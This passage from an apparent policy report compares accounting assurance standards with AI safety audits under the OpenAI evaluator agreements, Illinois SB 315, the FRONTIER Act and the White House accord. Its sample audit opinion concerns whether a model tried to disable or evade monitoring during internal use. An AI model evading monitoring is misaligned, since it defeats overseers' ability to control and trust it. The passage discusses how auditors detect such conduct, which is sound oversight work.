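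The agreements include some of the steps that accountants take when a client restricts their work. Transluce can request more access and will report which requests OpenAI approved and declined. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, much as an auditor takes them to management and then to the board.

Apollo took the work even though, EconoTimes reports, it had said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Accountants would be stricter, because ISAE 3000 has a rule against accepting work that is likely to end in a disclaimer. That rule would prevent OpenAI from advertising an assurance engagement that could never produce a conclusion, but it would also have kept Apollo from learning anything. Apollo and OpenAI call the work a pilot, which is a reasonable compromise as long as neither presents it as assurance.

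### A model qualified conclusion

No assessor in these agreements has to use the accountants' wording, but it would make their results easier to interpret. Suppose OpenAI claims that a model, here called Model A, never tried to evade monitoring during internal use. An assessor obtains the records of eleven of the twelve systems that ran it. OpenAI withholds those of the last system because they describe security weaknesses that it has not yet fixed. At reasonable assurance, the report might read:

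> OpenAI states that Model A made no attempt to disable or evade monitoring during internal use between 1 October and 31 December 2026. Appendix 1 defines an attempt. According to computing logs, twelve systems ran the model. We obtained complete activity records for eleven and tested whether the monitors on those systems worked. OpenAI withheld the records of the twelfth, which its security team uses and which accounted for 4% of the model's activity. We could not obtain other evidence of what the model did there. In our opinion, except for any attempts that Model A may have made on the twelfth system, OpenAI's statement is fair in all material respects. We give no opinion on other models, on later periods or on whether Model A is safe.

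The exception identifies the possible error in OpenAI's claim, as American auditing rules require, so readers know where an attempt could have gone unnoticed. In a limited-assurance report, the second paragraph would keep the exception but say that nothing had come to the assessor's attention to suggest the rest of the statement was materially wrong.

The figure of 4% does not by itself justify a qualified conclusion. If the security team removes the model's usual restrictions and asks it to attack computers, the missing records may cover the system on which evasion was most likely. The assessor should then disclaim a conclusion:

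> OpenAI withheld the records of the system where attempts to evade monitoring were most likely. We therefore could not obtain enough evidence to reach a conclusion on OpenAI's statement, and we do not express one.

OpenAI could instead limit its claim to the eleven systems, and the assessor could give a clean opinion on that claim. The report would need to name the excluded system prominently. Otherwise, readers would probably assume the opinion covered all of the company's internal use.

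### AEF-1 and the assessors' bargaining power

Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard of "minimum operating conditions" from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. NPR reports that AEF-1 includes questions about how an evaluation took place and about the evaluator's conflicts of interest. Several organisations have adopted it voluntarily. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also Transluce's head of governance, so Transluce is not fully independent of the group that issued the standard.

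AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. By that standard, SecureBio's evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model was hurried. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days with Astra before its release. It reduced the scope of its evaluation and ended up with only four days. Transluce's six weeks would comfortably exceed 20 business days, even with a break for Christmas.

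Such a disclosure is useful, but like the reports without opinions that some American accountants issued before 1949, it leaves readers to work out how the shortage of time affects the results. AI assessors could publish their AEF-1 answers and add a conclusion that takes the restrictions into account. Transluce has promised to do part of this by explaining how any refusal of access affected its conclusions.

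Disclosure also does little to improve the terms assessors work under. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said that the companies have all the bargaining power and "can almost dictate terms". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Until such laws exist, an assessor that rejects a developer's terms may lose access, and the developer can look for another assessor, as X did after FTI reached negative conclusions.

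## Laws and bills that require audits of AI developers

Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, but it leaves much of the audit's scope open. Capitol News Illinois (2026) describes the yearly audit as a first in the United States. A bill in Congress would add a second outside reviewer to judge whether a developer's safety policy is good enough.

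### What the Illinois audit covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are mainly risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

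The Illinois Act requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which is section 10. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) both describe the audit too broadly, as one of compliance with the whole Act.

| Duty | Section | Part of the audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish, follow and update a framework | 10 | Yes |
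| Publish a transparency report with each new model | 10 | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | 10 | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | 10 | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours | 15 | No |
| File a yearly statement of ownership and contacts | 18 | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | 20 | No |

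A few lines later, the same subsection gives the auditor access to materials published under "this Act", so the drafters knew how to refer to the whole law. The narrower reading is therefore stronger, though section 17 offers the best argument for the law firms' reading. That section lets developers follow federal rules instead if those rules require equivalent audits, which it describes as covering "critical safety incident reporting", as if the Illinois audits did too. But section 17 only sets a test for federal rules and gives the Illinois auditor no extra duties.

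The auditor may still examine some incident reports, because the framework must describe how the company responds to incidents and the company must follow it. The auditor can test a promise that staff will notify the state within 72 hours, but has little to test if the company promises only an "appropriate response".

Because of the ban on misleading statements, the auditor has to look well beyond the framework and consider what the company tells the public about catastrophic risk. A statement does not break the rule if it was reasonable and the company made it in good faith.

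### Assurance without a stated level

The Act does not specify a level of assurance. The auditor must describe whether the developer "substantially complied", and the lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results. A signed, positive statement suggests reasonable assurance, but the Act does not prevent an auditor from basing it on interviews and a few tests.

The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants normally use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean their rules for auditing financial statements, which require reasonable assurance but mostly do not fit an AI company's safety work. The AICPA's attestation standards, which cover other subjects, fit better. They do not allow a review of compliance with a law or of internal controls, so an accountant who wanted to give a conclusion under those standards would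 need to do the fuller examination.

The Act requires the auditor to be competent, including having experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, but does not require the auditor to be an accountant. A technical testing organisation could qualify and claim to follow some other set of best practices.

AnIntent reports that NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, objected that no recognised standards exist for these audits. This objection is only partly right. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run biological weapons tests on every model before release. Existing standards do not specify how difficult the tests should be, but an auditor can still check whether the company kept its promise, as in the safety gate example.

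The objection is stronger for another part of the report, a "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls. The Act gives no criteria for judging those controls. One auditor might accept a manager's signature before each release, while another might expect software that blocks the release until testing is complete.

The Act does not assign any agency to write detailed audit rules. The state's emergency management agency can recommend changes to the law in its yearly report, but the first report is not due until January 2029. Until then, auditors will largely have to decide for themselves how to conduct the audits, and developers can choose their auditor.

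The first audits may also cover only a short period. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties both begin on 1 January 2028. The Act does not state what period an audit must cover or when the auditor must finish. An audit completed in March 2028 could cover at most three months of compliance with the framework duty, and an audit of the whole year could not finish until 2029.

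### Qualified conclusions and refused access

An auditor could give a qualified opinion under the Act, although the Act does not mention the four types of opinion that accountants use. The auditor must describe every material deviation and the reasons for it, and could write, for example, that a developer substantially complied except that it released one model before completing the tests.

Compliance might still be "substantial" if the company published an update two days late, but not if it skipped the weapons tests on its most capable model.

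A disclaimer is harder to reconcile with the Act. The auditor is entitled to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, but the Act does not mention interviews or direct access to computer systems. The company may require the auditor to read documents on site and restrict note-taking. If the company withholds important records, the auditor may be unable to determine whether it complied, but the Act still requires the auditor to state this in the report.

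The auditor should then disclaim a conclusion and explain why. The Illinois attorney general could argue that the company had failed to obtain the required audit, a violation that carries a penalty of up to $1 million the first time. The Act does not settle whether that argument would succeed. The SEC's rule for company accounts is clearer, because an audit with such a gap does not meet the filing requirement.

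State officials may also be unable to see everything the auditor found. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send the state a copy. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact what it shows them too. The FTC, by contrast, can read Facebook's privacy assessments in full.

### Two examiners in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). The bill would divide the work between a compliance auditor and a licensed verifier.

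The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a compliance auditor to report each year on whether a developer substantially complied with its own framework. Much of the wording matches the Illinois law, but the audit would not cover transparency reports or public statements. The auditor would have better access than under the Illinois law, because it would also have access to personnel and systems. The bill replaces "auditing standards" with "auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", which leaves the required level of work even less certain.

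The verifier would judge whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would need one. A new official in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, or IVOs. The process would work like this:

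1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Commerce Department and the developer. It describes any weaknesses, the corrections needed and any limits on the verifier's access.
2. The developer has 14 days to describe its response.
3. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier must send a further report within seven days of reaching that view.

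A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then temporarily suspend the model's development or use.

The duty to correct old findings suits AI well because a developer's models can change soon after an audit. Under the Illinois law, a developer could receive a clean report in March and build a much more capable model in April, and the auditor would have no duty to say anything until the next audit.

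The bill does not specify a level of assurance for either examiner. Commerce would set minimum requirements for the verifiers' assessments and could include a level of assurance in them. The verifier must disclose a material limit on access, but the bill does not specify when that limit should prevent a favourable opinion.

### How much risk is acceptable

The verifier uses an unusual standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

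Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion of benefits in a year, and the only catastrophe it could cause would cost $1 trillion. On a simple comparison of expected values, the risk is acceptable if

p × $1 trillion < $50 billion, or p < 5%

where p is the chance of the catastrophe that year. Most people would be alarmed by a 4% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, but the model would pass. If the verifier expected only $10 billion of benefits, the limit would fall to 1%. At $200 billion it would rise to 20%. Two verifiers could therefore agree completely about the danger and reach opposite conclusions because they disagreed about the economy.

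The definition also does not require a developer to adopt every safeguard worth its cost. Suppose the risk is 2%, so the expected loss is $20 billion, and a $10 million filter would halve that risk. The filter would prevent $10 billion of expected losses, but the developer could pass without it because the model's $50 billion of benefits already exceed the $20 billion expected loss.

Commerce might correct some of this through its minimum requirements for frameworks. For example, it could set a maximum probability for each kind of catastrophe and require developers to explain why they rejected an inexpensive safeguard.

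### The bill's prospects and its effect on Illinois

The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) reports that Frank Pallone is in line to become the committee's chairman in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to want action on AI, but that its form is still unclear.

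If the federal bill passed in its present form, it would probably end the Illinois audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the state laws that the bill aims to override. The bill would give the largest developers a verifier who could criticise a weak framework, but the public would lose the Illinois auditor's check on misleading safety claims. The bill prohibits knowingly false statements in transparency reports but does not require the compliance auditor to look for them.

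### California's bills and the White House accord

California legislators have considered two bills on private examiners of AI. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct.

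The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. Donald Trump and leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises its commitments as internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a clause under which an "external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An independent committee of the company's board receives the results. The accord establishes no common auditor or single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet and develop standards together.

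The words "as intended" let the company decide what its controls are for, much as Facebook wrote the criteria for its privacy assessments. Permitting an "evaluator" as an alternative also allows technical studies that do not examine all of a company's controls, such as those under OpenAI's November agreements.

### A weak framework that the developer follows

Suppose a developer called Brightwater publishes a framework that covers all ten topics on the Illinois list, most of them in one sentence. Before releasing a model, staff ask it 20 questions about making biological weapons. They treat the model as dangerous only if it answers all 20 correctly. A manager reads a summary of monitoring alerts once a week.

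The newest model answers 19 questions correctly, so Brightwater releases it without extra safeguards. The manager reads every weekly summary, and the company keeps every other promise in its framework.

| Instrument | What the examiner could attest |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Brightwater substantially complied with section 10, if its other documents and its public statements are also in order |
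| FRONTIER Act, compliance auditor | Brightwater substantially complied with its framework |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The framework is inadequate, unless the verifier believes that the model's benefits outweigh the risk anyway |
| SB 813, as introduced | The model meets the certifying body's standards, which might be stricter than the framework |
| AB 1405 | Nothing in particular, because the bill regulates auditors and sets no safety standard for Brightwater |
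| White House accord | Brightwater's controls are operating as intended |

The Illinois auditor could object if Brightwater announced that its tests had shown the model could not help anyone make a biological weapon. A score of 19 correct answers out of 20 would make that claim misleading and hard to defend as reasonable. The auditor would have a much weaker case if Brightwater said only that the model had passed the tests in its published framework. The company could therefore improve its chance of a clean report by claiming less, without making the model any safer.

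The Illinois penalties also give Brightwater a reason to keep its framework weak. A developer can pay up to $1 million for its first violation of its own framework and up to $3 million for each later one. If Brightwater promised expert testing before every internal release, it could be fined for failing to do it. The federal bill would reduce this problem by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for every framework. But the bill's compliance auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its framework, so someone else would have to enforce the minimum requirements.

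### The case for licensed verifiers

Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark set out the general idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government supervises a few regulators instead of writing technical rules for every company.

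Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for this approach, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislators can rewrite the rules. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants competing verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, says that the AI industry's specialists have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department.

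This argument is strongest for testing methods. A law that required Brightwater's 20 questions would be useless as soon as models could answer them all. A licensed verifier could replace the questions within weeks, and Commerce could revoke the licence of any verifier that kept using obsolete tests.

Keller Scholl objects that competition will reward verifiers for speed and leniency. The developer chooses the verifier and wants to release its model soon, while the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in the choice. A verifier that takes three months and demands expensive changes may therefore lose business to one that takes three weeks and demands none. The Gujarat pollution audits and the factory inspections suggest that examiners report less when the companies they examine pay them.

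The bill allows Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved do not keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, so supporters can answer that a lenient verifier risks its licence. But real catastrophes would be too rare to expose most lenient verifiers. Suppose a strict verifier keeps its client's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at 1%, while a lenient verifier lets it rise to 2%. Over ten years, the strict verifier's client has a 90% chance (0.99^10) of causing none and the lenient verifier's client has an 82% chance (0.98^10), so their records would usually look the same.

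Repeating some of the assessments would expose poor work much sooner. The bill lets Commerce order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings. If Commerce repeated a random fifth of all six-monthly assessments, it would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of the ten that a verifier carries out for a client over five years. Commerce would need to give the repeat to a different verifier, since the first has a strong incentive to confirm its own result.

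The bill also protects verifiers from most lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed verifier only for deliberate misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and they would have to meet a high standard of proof. They could not sue for ordinary carelessness, which French courts held TÜV Rheinland liable for over the PIP implants. Some protection is reasonable, because damages from a single catastrophe could bankrupt almost any verifier, and few organisations would accept that risk. A cap on damages would also protect verifiers, but would leave them a financial reason to be careful.

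### Government review and independent funding

Government staff could do the reviews. They would have no client to lose, and a developer could not replace them with a more agreeable team. But the agency would need people who understand the newest models, and AI companies pay such people far more than government agencies usually can. An agency with too few experts might delay a harmless model, or rely on the developer's explanation and approve a dangerous one. Political leaders could also press the agency to clear a favoured company.

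In a mixed system, private specialists would do most of the testing, and the government would choose them, pay them and repeat some of their work. IAPP reports that an earlier draft of the federal bill had the states license the verifiers. A verifier might then have sought its licence in the state with the weakest rules, so the introduced bill's single federal licensing office is an improvement. But under that bill, each developer would still hire its own verifier.

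The bill has other provisions meant to protect verifiers' independence. Commerce must write rules on conflicts of interest and the disclosure of funding, and the Government Accountability Office must report every year on how independent the verifiers are. But very few developers would be large enough to need a verifier. If five developers shared three verifiers, at least one verifier would have only one client, and the others might have two each. Losing a client could cost a verifier half or all of its income from this work.

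Legislators could remove that pressure by collecting a fee from every large developer and paying auditors from the pooled money. Illinois already has a way to collect such a fee, because it charges developers a share of what it costs to administer its law. If a fairly thorough audit costs $1 million, as Brundage and his colleagues estimate, ten developers would need to contribute a total of about $10 million a year. A public agency would assign the auditors, and a developer that disliked a finding could dispute the evidence but could not hire a different auditor.
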